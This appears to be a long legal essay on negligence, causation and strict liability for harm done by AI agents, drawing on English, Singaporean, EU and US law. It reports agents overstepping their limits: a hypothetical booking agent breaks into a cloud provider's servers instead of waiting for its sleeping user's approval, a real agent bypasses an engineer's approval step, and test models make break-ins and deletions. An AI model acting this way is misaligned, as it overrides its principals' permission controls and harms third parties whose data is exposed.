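An English court might have to decide whether to treat an agent as human, because Lord Reid's test is harder on claimants when the link is human. At the invented deletion rate from the discussion of coding agents, a single vague instruction has roughly a 1 in 7,000 chance of ending in a serious deletion, which is nowhere near the "very likely" that the test requires of a human link. But a company that handles 10,000 such instructions a year has a 76% chance of at least one serious deletion. If a court treated the agent as human, the outcome could depend on whether it considered one instruction or a year of them.

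There is a stronger reason for not treating the agent as human. *Legal Causation and AI* (2024), a chapter in a handbook edited by Ernest Lim and Phillip Morgan, warns that if AI could be an intervening agent, using it would have "liability-avoiding effects". For example, if a landlord employs a caretaker who carelessly lets the pipes freeze, the landlord is vicariously liable, which means liable for the employee's wrong without being at fault. If the landlord used an AI agent instead, vicarious liability would probably not apply. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a person and commits no wrong of its own. If the agent's choices also broke the chain of causation, the landlord would avoid liability by replacing the caretaker with AI.

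The Taskforce closes part of this gap with non-delegable duties, which a person cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) says that a hospital that relies on a faulty diagnostic tool cannot blame the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care the hospital took on. Employers have a similar duty to provide a safe system of work. But these duties depend on particular relationships, and the Taskforce's examples do not include upstairs and downstairs neighbours.

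Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, argues that words like "autonomous" and "unpredictable" wrongly suggest that the software inflicted the harm, when people's decisions about data, design and use produced it through the software. Kim calls such harm "AI-mediated". Judges and legislators who accept the usual description may underestimate how much people could have done to prevent the harm, and may fail to connect it to anyone's conduct. *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* also questions the conventional view that a system's autonomy makes it hard to attribute its actions to developers or operators.

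Kim's account of the technology is less convincing than the legal point. Kim describes machine learning as automated model fitting, in which the relationship between input and output is known and deterministic. That may be true of the arithmetic, but nobody could have used it to predict that an agent fixing a login was about to delete a database. It also doesn't show which of the many people involved was careless, and Kim accepts that the main difficulty is causation spread across so many of them. Still, a court can agree that an agent chose its own course in every practical sense and yet refuse to treat that choice as an intervening act. Oliver's discussion of later acts in *Lamb* concerned the free act of "a responsible third person". An AI agent can't be sued in the defendant's place, or even prosecuted, as an intervening wrongdoer normally can.

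### The Taskforce's statement of 7 July 2026

The Taskforce reached much the same position in its Legal Statement, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted. The statement covers how English private law treats harm that nobody caused deliberately. Lavy told the Law Gazette that the drafters had set out the existing law without giving opinions on what it should be. He said that in most real examples, the cause of the harm is somebody's use of AI, or sometimes a decision not to use it.

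The Taskforce treats misuse by outsiders separately from an AI system's own acts. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) illustrates this with the Taskforce's example of a knife. The manufacturer knows that some buyers may stab people, but a criminal's independent decision to do so will usually break the chain of causation. A developer is similarly unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse of its AI unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The Taskforce recognised that an AI system's autonomous acts are close in substance to human decisions, but there may be no person to hold responsible for them. It concluded that the developer, the deployer or both would very probably be liable for harm from such acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

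The Taskforce also compares an AI system to a child. Mandagere reports that courts do not usually treat a child's act as breaking the chain, even when the child acts deliberately. In a 1955 case, a boy of four wandered out of his nursery school through an open gate, and a lorry driver died swerving to avoid him. The authority that ran the school was liable to the driver's widow. The child is a better comparison for AI agents than the burglar, since somebody was supposed to be watching the child. The comparison also keeps the requirement of fault, because parents and teachers are liable only for careless supervision.

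The Taskforce's conclusion concerns intervening causes, and it means that the agent's act will probably not relieve a careless developer or deployer of liability. A claimant still has to prove the carelessness. This is easy to miss because the conclusion, read on its own, could sound like a rule that developers pay unless they can show that the act was a surprise. The Taskforce expects the result to depend on what the system could do, how autonomous it was and how closely someone supervised it or should have done.

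The Taskforce's wording is also odd because it refers to *acts* of an unforeseeable kind, while the ordinary rule on remoteness concerns *damage* of an unforeseeable kind. Sometimes only one of the two is surprising. When an agent lowers the heating to save money, its act is predictable but the resulting flood is not. When the Mythos 5 agent published a malicious package for an invented company to install, hardly anyone would have predicted the act, but the resulting break-in was an obvious kind of harm. A developer in the second case might try to avoid liability by relying on the Taskforce's exception. The older cases suggest that this argument should fail, although they also show that the outcome depends heavily on the meaning of "kind".

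### A lamp and a cauldron

The modern rule comes from *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound*, a case about a fire in Sydney Harbour. A ship's crew had spilled furnace oil, and a reasonable person would not have expected it to burn on water. The Privy Council decided that careless defendants are liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Two years later, British judges applied the rule to two explosions.

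In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp down the hole. After they had climbed out, the younger boy knocked the lamp in. Some of the paraffin vaporised and exploded, sending flames thirty feet high, and he fell into the hole and was badly burned. The experts agreed that no one would have expected an explosion. *Remoteness of Damages*, a 1965 law review note, reports the defence's argument that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind from anything to be expected of a small naked flame. The Scottish courts had found for the Post Office, but the House of Lords found for the boy, because burns were foreseeable and the explosion was only an unusual way of getting burned. Lord Reid said the lamp was "a known source of danger" and that its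 unpredictable behaviour was no defence.

The accident in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963) happened in a factory that hardened metal parts in a bath of molten cyanide at 800°C. Someone accidentally knocked the bath's asbestos cement cover into the liquid. Nobody was worried, and two men went closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned several people, including Mr Doughty, who had come to deliver a message. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for more than twenty years. Only experiments after the accident showed that the material gave off water when heated above 500°C, which then turned to steam. The trial judge awarded Doughty £150, but the Court of Appeal overturned the award.

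Doughty's lawyer relied on *Hughes*. He argued that everyone knew an object falling into the bath might splash someone, and that an eruption was just a more dramatic way for hot liquid to get out. Lord Pearce had helped decide *Hughes* nine months earlier and had called the boy's accident "but a variant of the foreseeable". He now thought it "quite unrealistic" to call the eruption a variant of a splash.

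Either case could have gone the other way if the harm had been described differently. The boy would have lost if "kind" had meant an explosion of paraffin vapour, and Doughty would have had a good chance if it had meant burns from hot liquid leaving the bath. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects the same dispute in American cases about AI agents, with claimants describing the risk in general terms and defendants pointing to the particular chain of events.

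The two decisions are easier to reconcile if we ask why anyone should have been more careful. The workmen should have guarded the manhole because children might fall in or burn themselves, and one child fell in and was burned. The factory had a reason to stop things from splashing into the bath, but apparently no splash hurt anyone. Nobody then knew that the cover could cause an eruption, so, as Lord Justice Diplock pointed out, the factory could have dipped it in on purpose without being careless. This is close to the American rule that the harm must result from the risk that made the conduct wrongful. This approach gives lawyers a starting point, though they can still argue over how to describe that risk.

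For most AI agents in 2026, the lamp is the better comparison, because developers know that agents act on bad guesses, even if they can't predict each one. The cauldron would be a good comparison if an agent failed because of an unsuspected property that only later experiments revealed. A company whose agent later failed in the same way could not use the same excuse.

### The flood under a broad and a narrow description

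Since nobody can be vicariously liable for the home agent, the neighbour's case must rest on something the owner or the developer did or failed to do.

If the harm is described broadly, as water damage from a pipe that froze after the agent turned down the heating in winter, it was plainly foreseeable. The agent's act was foreseeable too, since turning down the heating is the obvious way to keep the bills down. The developer could not argue that the owner's vague instruction broke the chain of causation, because such a product is sold to handle vague instructions. If the harm is described narrowly, as the freezing of an unrecorded pipe at a setting that protects ordinary ones, nobody could have foreseen it and the claim would fail.

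On these facts, though, the neighbour would probably lose on the broad description too. The neighbour must show carelessness as well as foreseeable harm, and frost protection is what people use to deal with the foreseeable risk. Neither the owner nor the developer had any record of the pipe. The neighbour must also show that the flood would not have happened without the carelessness, so a complaint about the temperature fails if the pipe would have frozen even in a warm flat.

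The neighbour's best argument is that the owner could have taken a precaution that works even if no one knows where the pipes are. Suppose a court found that a careful owner would have turned off the water before a long absence in January, and that this would have prevented the flood. The owner would then owe the neighbour €26,000 if the court described the harm broadly, assuming that the lost data and client files were on a computer the water ruined, but nothing if it described the harm narrowly. The court should choose the broad description, because the reason for turning off the water is that some pipe might burst, and it hardly matters which.

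The developer's position could change in the same way. A court might find that a reasonable developer would have made the agent remind people to turn off the water before it lowered the heating in an empty home. The reminder would have taken almost no effort and required no knowledge of the building. If the owner would have followed it, the developer would also be liable for the €26,000 on the broad description and for nothing on the narrow one. If both were at fault, the neighbour could claim the whole sum from either of them, but only once, and the two could then ask a court to divide it between them.

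The shop's €6,000, by contrast, is pure economic loss, which English courts seldom allow in negligence, however the flood is described. Lord Denning might also have asked whether the neighbour had insured the furniture and, if so, left that part of the loss with the insurer, though a home insurance policy is less likely to pay for a broken wrist.

### Whether unpredictability pays

If developers escape liability when an agent's acts are of an unforeseeable kind, they may seem to have a reason to build agents that nobody can predict. Abungu worries that the independence and ability to learn that make these systems useful could also protect developers from liability. A developer might even prefer not to run tests that would reveal what its agent is likely to do.

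The last worry is the easiest to answer. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable developer would have anticipated, and a reasonable developer tests its product. A developer that avoided testing would therefore be in a worse position than one that tested and missed something.

A more ambitious answer, which also came up in IMDA's working group, is that the unpredictability is itself foreseeable, because everyone knows that agents do surprising things. Abungu adds that developers create this unpredictability by choosing designs that perform well over designs that people can interpret, and by giving up direct control so that their agents can work alone. Abungu argues that it would be unfair to let developers use it as a defence, and so wants American courts to relax the foreseeability requirement, at least where people are physically injured.

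An 1889 Scottish case, which Lord Reid discussed in *Dorset Yacht*, supports a moderate version of this answer. A promoter advertised that a balloonist would come down at a recreation ground in Edinburgh. The balloonist landed in a nearby field, and the crowd rushed in after him, broke the fences and trampled the crops. The promoter could not have known which field he would land in, but farmland surrounded the ground and crowds tend to follow balloons. The court let the farmer's claim go forward.

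The promoter could foresee specifically that a crowd would damage somebody's crops. "Agents do surprising things" is not specific in that way, and if it were enough on its own, negligence would come close to strict liability. In *Doughty*, it was common knowledge that some substances would explode in the bath, but the Court of Appeal did not think this obliged the factory to guard against every substance that might turn out to do so.

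For many agents, a developer can identify possible harms more definitely by looking at the agent's tools than at its reasoning. Abungu gives the example of a home agent that turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep and sets fire to something nearby. Nobody may ever learn why it turned on the stove. But an agent that can turn on a stove can start a fire, just as an agent with a token that lets it delete storage can destroy a database. The developer can list such harms before release without predicting the agent's decisions. This works less well for an agent with a web browser, a bank card and permission to do whatever seems useful, because the list would include most of the ways of harming someone with a computer. A court might reasonably say that a company that gives an agent such wide powers has accepted a similarly wide range of foreseeable harm.

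Unpredictability can still help a defendant at an earlier stage of the case, when the court decides whether anyone was careless. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's view that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict. This is consistent with *Hughes*, where the manner of the accident was irrelevant because the workmen had already been careless. A failure that no one could predict may also be one that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. The availability of a simple precaution, such as a delay before deletions or a reminder about the water, will sometimes defeat that defence. If no such precaution existed, the claim in negligence fails. The Taskforce, as quoted by Freshfields, accepts that "the risk of harm lies where it falls" unless some form of strict liability applies.

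## Singapore's booking agent: harm although everyone took care

IMDA's paper on AI agents uses an invented case to compare how negligence and strict liability would deal with an agent that harms strangers. The working group behind the paper consisted of more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company employees.

### A class that opens at midnight

Alice uses a personal assistant from Company Y. It is a computer-use agent, which reads images of the screen and clicks and types as a person would. One firm developed the model, another provides the software that carries out the clicks, and Y built the agent from the two. Alice keeps a document with her name, phone number and card details on cloud company Z's servers, and has given the agent a secure link to it. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, unless she has explicitly said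 otherwise. Her examples are making purchases and opening sensitive data that she has not already authorised.

One day she tells the agent to sign up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent cannot read the document because Z's service is down for maintenance, so it breaks into Z's servers to get it. The break-in prolongs Z's outage and accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Thieves use the data to impersonate some of these customers, who lose money. According to the agent's recorded reasoning, it considered the break-in a high-impact action and would have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

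### Whether the agent disobeyed

IMDA's group describes the break-in as a deviation from Alice's instructions, and this seems right. Her rule had one exception, for explicit instructions to the contrary, and she had given none. The rule did not cover what the agent should do if she could not answer. But the agent still needed her permission while she was asleep, and nothing in the facts suggests that it tried to wake her.

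In the agent's defence, Alice's instructions were hard to reconcile. She wanted it to make a booking at midnight, when she would be asleep, but also to check with her before buying anything. A sensible assistant might have concluded that she had already approved the price of the class. That would excuse a payment, but not a break-in. She had also authorised the agent to read the document, though only through the link.

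A member of the group described a real incident with the same problem. An agent had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change before it went live. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way around the approval.

Without Alice's rule, her instructions would not have mentioned break-ins, but the agent still would not have filled that gap reasonably, because nobody could read "sign up for the class" as permission to break into a company's servers. Y's terms of use also prohibit illegal activities, although they are addressed to users and the agent may never have received them. It has become harder to argue that nobody could foresee such an act, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models two months after the group published its paper. Those incidents show that an agent may break into the wrong company while pursuing its task,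 but they happened in security tests, so they do not show that a booking assistant is likely to do the same.

The case falls between obedience and disobedience only if the agent acts differently. Suppose Alice asks only for the booking, and the agent reloads Z's page every few seconds until the service returns, as she might have done herself. The repeated requests trigger an undiscovered fault in Z's maintenance software, which makes other customers' documents public. Alice gave no instruction about reloading, the agent's choice was reasonable, and nobody foresaw the result. This version is more useful than the break-in for testing the proposed solutions, because the break-in looks too much like something a careful company should have prevented.

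### Whether anyone owed the strangers a duty

To establish a duty of care in Singapore, a claimant must show that harm was reasonably foreseeable and that the parties had a close enough relationship (proximity). Policy considerations can still defeat the duty. IMDA's group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the parties could foreseeably harm Z and its customers, but it was less sure about proximity. Y had no dealings with Z's customers, and if it owed them a duty, it might owe one to everyone whose data an agent could reach.

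One reply is that companies build these agents for large-scale use, and people already expect companies to fix security flaws after release. Some members of the group also argued that control creates proximity, because a company that decides what an agent can do ought to have in mind the people it could harm. The argument from control is more helpful because it suggests a limit on Y's duty to strangers, which would cover only risks that Y could reduce through its own design.

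Y's terms warn that the agent may take unexpected actions and state that users are responsible for them. The group thought such a disclaimer might narrow Y's duty or prevent one from arising. This is plausible if Alice sues, because she accepted the terms, but much less so if Z's customers sue, because they had no reason to read them.

Alice probably has a more direct relationship with Z than any of the companies do, since she stores a document there and presumably accepted Z's terms of service. If those terms make customers responsible for what their software does to Z's systems, Z could sue her for breach of contract without proving that she was careless. She would then be the easiest party to sue, even though she took the most visible precaution.

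### What each party could have done

The group started from what each party controlled and asked what reasonable care would have required in this case.

| Party | Measures the group considered |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow users' instructions; build in safeguards against illegal or harmful acts; tell the businesses that use the model about remaining weaknesses, such as how often it asks for confirmation |
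| Tool provider | Make sure the tool works correctly; possibly block websites known to be harmful, and disclose the limits of such safeguards |
| System provider (Y) | Test whether the agent follows instructions and avoids illegal acts; add safeguards if the results are poor; give users ways to oversee the agent; disclose remaining risks |
| User (Alice) | Tell the agent to ask before sensitive or high-impact acts; watch what it does |

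The tool provider has the best defence. Its software correctly carried out the clicks the model chose, and a firm that handles individual clicks may be unable to tell that together they amount to a break-in. The group thought the result might have been different if the agent had gone through a website already known to be harmful.

For Alice, the group suggested the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", since Y marketed the agent to the general public. She took the first measure on her list by writing her rule. It would be harsh to blame her for not taking the second and watching the agent, because an assistant that needs watching at midnight is not much use. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, adds that people are bad at paying constant attention to routine work, and that frequent warnings make them less alert to the important ones. If Alice had left out her rule, she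 would have missed a measure on the list, but ordinary users probably don't know they should write such rules, and Y could have added the same sentence to every task.

The model developer and Y are harder to judge. One failure does not prove that either was careless, because no known training method makes a model obey every instruction. A court would want to know how often the agent ignored such rules in tests and what the companies did about it.

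The agent had labelled the break-in a high-impact action before carrying it out. If Y's software could read that label, Y could also have made it block the action until Alice replied, whatever the tests showed. A working block would have stopped the agent even if the model disregarded Alice's rule, which was only text. The group listed oversight features among Y's reasonable measures, but its facts do not include such a block. Without one, it is far from obvious that Y took reasonable care.

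The group also considered whether Z should have protected itself specifically against agents, for example with CAPTCHAs. It assumed that Z had followed industry standards. If Z had not, a court could reduce Z's compensation to reflect its share of the blame, and Z might be liable to its own customers. Those standards may change as more agents use the web.

### Proving that carelessness made the difference

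The agent's recorded reasoning helps Alice on causation. It suggests that the agent would have ignored a better-worded rule too, so any flaw in her wording made no difference. The same evidence would help her even if she had written no rule at all. However, an agent's recorded reasoning is not conclusive evidence.

Causation is hard to prove against the model developer, because even a well-trained model sometimes makes harmful mistakes. Replaying the agent's decision many times, as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did with their own agents, could show how often better training would have prevented the break-in, but Z would need the developer's cooperation. The claim against Y is simpler, because a working block would have stopped the break-in regardless of why the model attempted it.

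Herbosch suggests that courts could borrow the loss-of-chance approach from medical negligence, which compensates a patient for a reduced chance of recovery. Suppose Z lost S$400,000, and careless training deprived it of a 40% chance of avoiding the break-in. Z would receive S$160,000, even though it could not show that better training would probably have prevented the break-in.

Whether the harm is too remote depends, as usual, on how it is described. IMDA's group thought it arguable that the break-in was an "abnormal and disproportionate escalation" for an assistant that handles daily errands. But an agent that can operate a browser and handle passwords can plainly expose private data, which is a fairly specific kind of harm. The customers' claim also depends on the thieves' choice to commit fraud. As with the escaped trainees in *Dorset Yacht*, that choice should not break the chain of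 causation, because preventing such fraud is one of the main reasons for keeping the data private.

### Why careful companies still leave losses behind

The group concluded that the break-in could have happened even if everyone took reasonable care. This is normal in negligence law, which never requires people to eliminate every risk. IMDA treats who should pay in that case as unresolved.

American judges sometimes explain the limit with the Learned Hand formula, which Herbosch applies to AI agents. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. When a precaution only reduces the risk, the test compares its burden with the expected loss it prevents.

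Suppose that, without special safeguards, Y's agents would cause outsiders losses averaging S$2 million a year. A block on high-impact actions would cost S$500,000 a year and prevent S$1 million of these losses, so reasonable care requires it. Employees who watched every task instead could prevent all the losses, but they would cost S$3 million a year. That is S$2.5 million more than the block to save the remaining S$1 million, so negligence law does not require it. Y can therefore meet its legal duty by installing the block, while outsiders still bear losses of S$1 million a year.

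### Whether a broader view of foreseeability would help

Abungu would make it easier for injured people to get past the first stage of an American negligence case, in which a judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care. Juries usually decide the later questions of whether the defendant was careless and whether the harm was too remote. In states such as New York, where judges look closely at the facts when deciding duty, a developer may get a claim dismissed before a jury hears it.

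Abungu gives the example of a hospital's scheduling agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this exact error. Under Abungu's proposal, when deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care, the judge would treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable. The jury would still consider foreseeability at the later stages. Abungu justifies this rule by arguing that developers chose the designs that make agents unpredictable.

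This would do little for the victims in Alice's case. The proposal covers only personal injury, and Z and its customers lost money. Extending it to financial loss would also do little, because IMDA's group had already accepted that the harm was foreseeable for the purposes of duty, and its doubts were about proximity. If Z had hosted hospital records and the longer outage had injured a patient, the proposal would get the patient's claim to a jury, but the patient would still lose if everyone had been careful. Abungu accepts this, and relies on it to answer the objection that developers would face open-ended liability.

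The argument from design choices also has a weakness. Abungu says that developers could use more transparent models, such as simple decision trees. But a decision tree could not run Alice's errands in a web browser, so developers' realistic alternatives are an agent with narrower powers or no agent at all. Abungu concedes that the risks of these designs are inseparable from their benefits. If so, the argument supports having developers pay for the harm as a cost of doing business, even when no reasonable developer would have foreseen it. It gives weaker support to the claim that they should have foreseen it.

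Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would relax foreseeability at a later stage. According to Abungu, Weil thinks a developer should be liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. That would help Z answer the argument that a break-in is too extraordinary a result of booking a class, but it would not help Z prove that anyone had been careless. Weil recognises this limit. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's research, lists the need to prove negligence as a shortcoming of current law.

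Herbosch thinks existing negligence law can handle most AI agents, because only the category of harm has to be foreseeable. Writing in 2025, he argued that AI systems performed specific tasks and therefore caused recognisable harms, such as wrong diagnoses and car crashes. He conceded that more autonomous agents might make even the category unpredictable. Alice's agent is closer to that kind than a program that reads medical scans is, since its possible mistakes range from booking the wrong class to exposing strangers' data. By December 2026 that range is better known, so the break-in would probably meet Herbosch's test. The reloading version is harder. Exposing private data is a foreseeable category of harm for such an agent, but reloading a page is not a careless way to cause it.

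Herbosch also favours strict liability for developers on economic grounds, except where a deployer made a free and informed choice to accept the risk, or where much of the agent's benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. Deployers would remain liable only for negligence, with a standard of care that rises with their knowledge of the agent. His broad use of "deployer" includes Alice. Y warned her generally about unexpected actions but did not mention break-ins, so she could hardly have made an informed choice to accept that risk.

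### Arguments over strict liability

IMDA's group disagreed about strict liability. Supporters said it would compensate victims without making them trace a fault through training, design and use. It might also give users more confidence and encourage companies to limit what their agents can do. Opponents feared that companies would avoid markets where they faced unlimited claims. An agent with internet access can spread harm more widely than a faulty appliance can.

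Some members compared an unpredictable agent to the water in *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which a reservoir burst and flooded a neighbouring mine. Under the rule from that case, a landowner may be liable without fault when something dangerous escapes. Others hesitated to call AI agents dangerous in this sense. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, similarly compares AI to dynamite and pet tigers, whose owners are strictly liable for the harm they cause. American law reserves strict liability of this kind for uncommon activities that create large risks even when people are careful. Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI fits this description, but the comparison is less convincing for an ordinary booking assistant.

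In the reloading version, Y's liability depends on how strict liability is defined. If Y had to pay for any harm its agent caused, it would have to compensate Z's customers for a fault in Z's own software. If liability required a defect in the agent, Y would probably owe nothing, because reloading a page is normal behaviour. The break-in would be much easier to attribute to a defect.

Opponents in the group also argued that strict liability would treat careful companies the same as careless ones, and so weaken the incentive to take care. It does treat them the same after any single accident, but over a year Y would still have an incentive to take care. With no safeguards, Y would pay S$2 million in compensation. With the block, it would pay S$1.5 million, including the cost of the block. With employees watching every task, it would pay S$3 million. Y would therefore choose the block, as it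 would under negligence law.

The two systems differ more over whether Y should offer the agent at all. Suppose the agent earns Y S$1.2 million a year before these costs. Under negligence law, Y pays for the block and keeps S$700,000, while outsiders lose S$1 million. Under strict liability, Y would bear that loss too and would probably withdraw or redesign the agent. But if users and others gain a further S$500,000 that Y cannot charge for, the benefits exceed the costs by S$200,000, and withdrawing the agent would be a mistake. Herbosch therefore makes an exception for benefits that go to other people. He suggests spreading part of the cost through insurance or public subsidies, so that the victim does not bear it.

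Users' incentives are a more serious concern. If Y always paid, Alice would have less reason to write her rule. The law could let Y recover money from users who knowingly switch off a safeguard, without reducing what Y pays to strangers.

A related objection to liability for unforeseeable harm is that people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu attributes this argument to the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating and replies that developers can still take general precautions. Y's block is a good example of such a precaution. In the reloading version, however, strict liability would compensate the victims but probably not make anyone more careful.

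### First payers, caps and distance

IMDA's group discussed several limited forms of strict liability without recommending any. Suppose Z lost S$400,000 and forty of its customers lost S$15,000 each, for a total of S$1 million.

The model developer, system provider and deployer could share liability, so that victims could sue any of them. The companies would then divide the cost in separate proceedings, which might take years because of the technical evidence. To avoid making victims wait, the law could name one company to pay them first. It could name Y if closeness to the user mattered most, or perhaps the model developer if ability to pay mattered most. If Y were named, it would pay the full S$1 million and could then try to recover, say, 60% from the model developer. That dispute would not affect the victims, but they might not be paid in full if Y became insolvent.

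A cap would make the risk easier to insure. With a cap of S$250,000 divided in proportion to the losses, each customer would receive S$3,750 and Z would receive S$100,000. The cap would therefore leave three-quarters of the loss with people who had no control over the agent.

The group also mentioned limiting liability to victims one or two "hops" away, without defining a hop. If Z, the cloud company, is one hop from the agent and its customers are two, a one-hop rule would compensate Z but not its customers, who are least able to protect themselves. A two-hop rule would cover both, unless a court counted the thieves as another hop. Counting hops is therefore a poor way to decide which harms the rule should cover.

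Strict liability could also apply only to high-risk uses or to services for consumers. A consumer-only rule would cover Alice's agent, but it would not protect Z's customers if a company's purchasing agent committed the same break-in. The group's other suggestion was to keep negligence and presume certain facts in the claimant's favour. That would help Z if Y had been careless and held the evidence, but not if Y could prove it had taken care.

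Several American proposals are also selective. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes blanket strict liability for AI harms. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the use and the harm. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation for some AI harms, with fixed benefits replacing the right to sue under state law. For financial and legal AI, Logue would keep the existing duties of care and loyalty and impose strict liability when a system fails to carry out a task properly. Any scheme that sorts cases by use is hard to apply to a general-purpose agent, which might book a class, move money and control the heating in one evening.

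In the heating example, the neighbour would recover €26,000 under a rule covering any harm the agent caused. The shop would also recover its €6,000, unless the rule excluded pure economic loss or more distant victims. Both might recover nothing under a rule that required a defect, since frost protection was a sensible setting.

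## The infected blood cases: defects that science could not have found

In most of Europe, the producer of a defective product has a complete defence if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale. Courts worked out what this development-risk defence means largely in cases about infected blood, where the producer knew that some of its products would hurt people but could not tell which ones. Developers of AI agents are in a similar position.

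### How the defence got into the 1985 directive

The member states of what is now the EU began discussing a common product liability law around 1970, after the thalidomide scandal, in which a drug taken during pregnancy harmed thousands of children. *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), the High Court judgment that is the main English case on the defence, recounts the drafting history. The European Commission's first draft made producers liable even for defects nobody could have known about. Opponents said that insurance against unforeseeable risks would be expensive and that the rule would discourage innovation. The Commission warned in 1979 that without such liability, consumers would have to bear "the risk of the unknown".

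As a compromise, the governments included the defence in Article 7(e) of the 1985 directive, but Article 15 let any state leave it out of its own law, as Luxembourg and Finland did. Germany kept the defence but, according to *Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products*, has a separate regime without it for licensed medicines. Five years after the directive, Stolker (1990) was still arguing against the defence in *Objections to the Development Risk Defence*.

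### Whose knowledge counts

The United Kingdom adopted the defence but reworded it. Under its Consumer Protection Act 1987, the defence depends on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered" the defect. The Commission thought this turned strict liability into negligence, because a company could escape liability by taking its industry's usual precautions, so it took the UK to court.

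The Commission lost *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) in the European Court of Justice because it could not point to any British court that had read the Act in this way, and because the Act itself tells judges to interpret it in line with the directive. But the court set a high standard for the defence. The producer must prove that even the most advanced knowledge of the time, in any field, would not have revealed the defect, provided that knowledge was accessible. The usual practice of the industry is irrelevant, and so is what the particular producer knew or could have known.

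Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court, illustrated accessibility with two imaginary studies. A European manufacturer could be expected to know of an American study in an international English-language journal, but not of one published in Chinese in a Manchurian journal that did not circulate outside the region. He also thought that one scientist's view that a product might be dangerous was enough to make the risk foreseeable, even if every other scientist disagreed. The court did not expressly adopt either point, but both sides in the English blood case accepted his opinion as the law.

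### Hepatitis C in donated blood

In *A v National Blood Authority*, 114 people sued because they had caught hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products on or after 1 March 1988, the day the Act took effect. Most were having surgery or had just given birth. One caught the virus at seven, after a road accident, and his body cleared it. Another caught it at 45 during routine surgery and eventually needed a liver transplant. The claimants relied only on strict liability and did not accuse the blood authorities of carelessness.

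Doctors had known since the 1940s that transfusions could transmit hepatitis. British blood centres began screening for hepatitis B in 1972, but by 1975 researchers had realised that something else was infecting patients. They called the illness "non-A, non-B hepatitis" because they did not know its cause. The American company Chiron announced on 10 May 1988 that it had identified the virus. A test followed in 1989, and screening began throughout England and Wales on 1 September 1991.

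Before then, specialists thought that between 1% and 3% of British blood carried the infection, according to the part of the judgment reprinted in Legal Guide's *Product Liability II*. If the rate was 2%, a patient who received ten bags from ten different donors had about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10) of receiving at least one infected bag. The blood service could have done this calculation in 1988, but it had no test that could find the infected bag. It could have used only two indirect tests, one for signs of liver trouble and the other for past exposure to hepatitis B. American blood banks had adopted both from 1986.

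In his judgment of 26 March 2001, Mr Justice Burton first held that the infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood. Doctors knew of the risk but rarely mentioned it to patients, so the public had not accepted the risk. The authorities argued that nobody can expect the impossible, but Burton refused to consider whether they could have avoided the infections, what it would have cost, or how useful blood is. He thought considering these questions would bring fault back into a law designed to remove it.

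### A known risk and an undetectable bag

The authorities then relied on the development-risk defence, arguing that they had to prove only that nobody could have discovered the infection in the particular bag. The claimants argued that the authorities had to prove that nobody could have discovered that blood carried this infection. Everyone agreed that this could have been discovered.

The wording of Article 7(e) does not settle the point. It refers to discovering "the existence of the defect", and each side objected that the other's reading required extra words. The authorities also pointed out that a neighbouring defence, for defects that arise after a product leaves the factory, clearly concerns the individual product.

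Burton decided the point by looking at the purpose of the defence, which was to avoid discouraging innovation by protecting producers from unknown risks. The authorities' reading would have protected them from known risks too. He held that a producer who knows of a risk and continues to supply the product does so "at his own risk", even if it cannot tell which items are dangerous. The High Court accepted that the blood service had a duty to keep supplying hospitals. Burton thought this made it more important for the service to accept responsibility for the resulting injuries, through insurance or otherwise.

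A defect in occasional items can therefore qualify for the defence only until accessible information reveals the problem. After that, later victims can recover damages even if each bad item remains undetectable.

The claims covered some weeks before Chiron's announcement, when scientists had not yet identified the virus. Burton still treated the risk as known, because scientists knew which illness patients were catching, how they caught it and roughly how often. A producer can therefore lose the defence even if nobody understands the cause of the defect.

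The government decided not to appeal because it did not want to keep the claimants waiting, although Lord Hunt, answering for it in Hansard (2001), said an appeal might have clarified parts of the judgment. Burton's reading therefore remained the decision of a single trial judge.

### A bottle, an oyster and a heart patient

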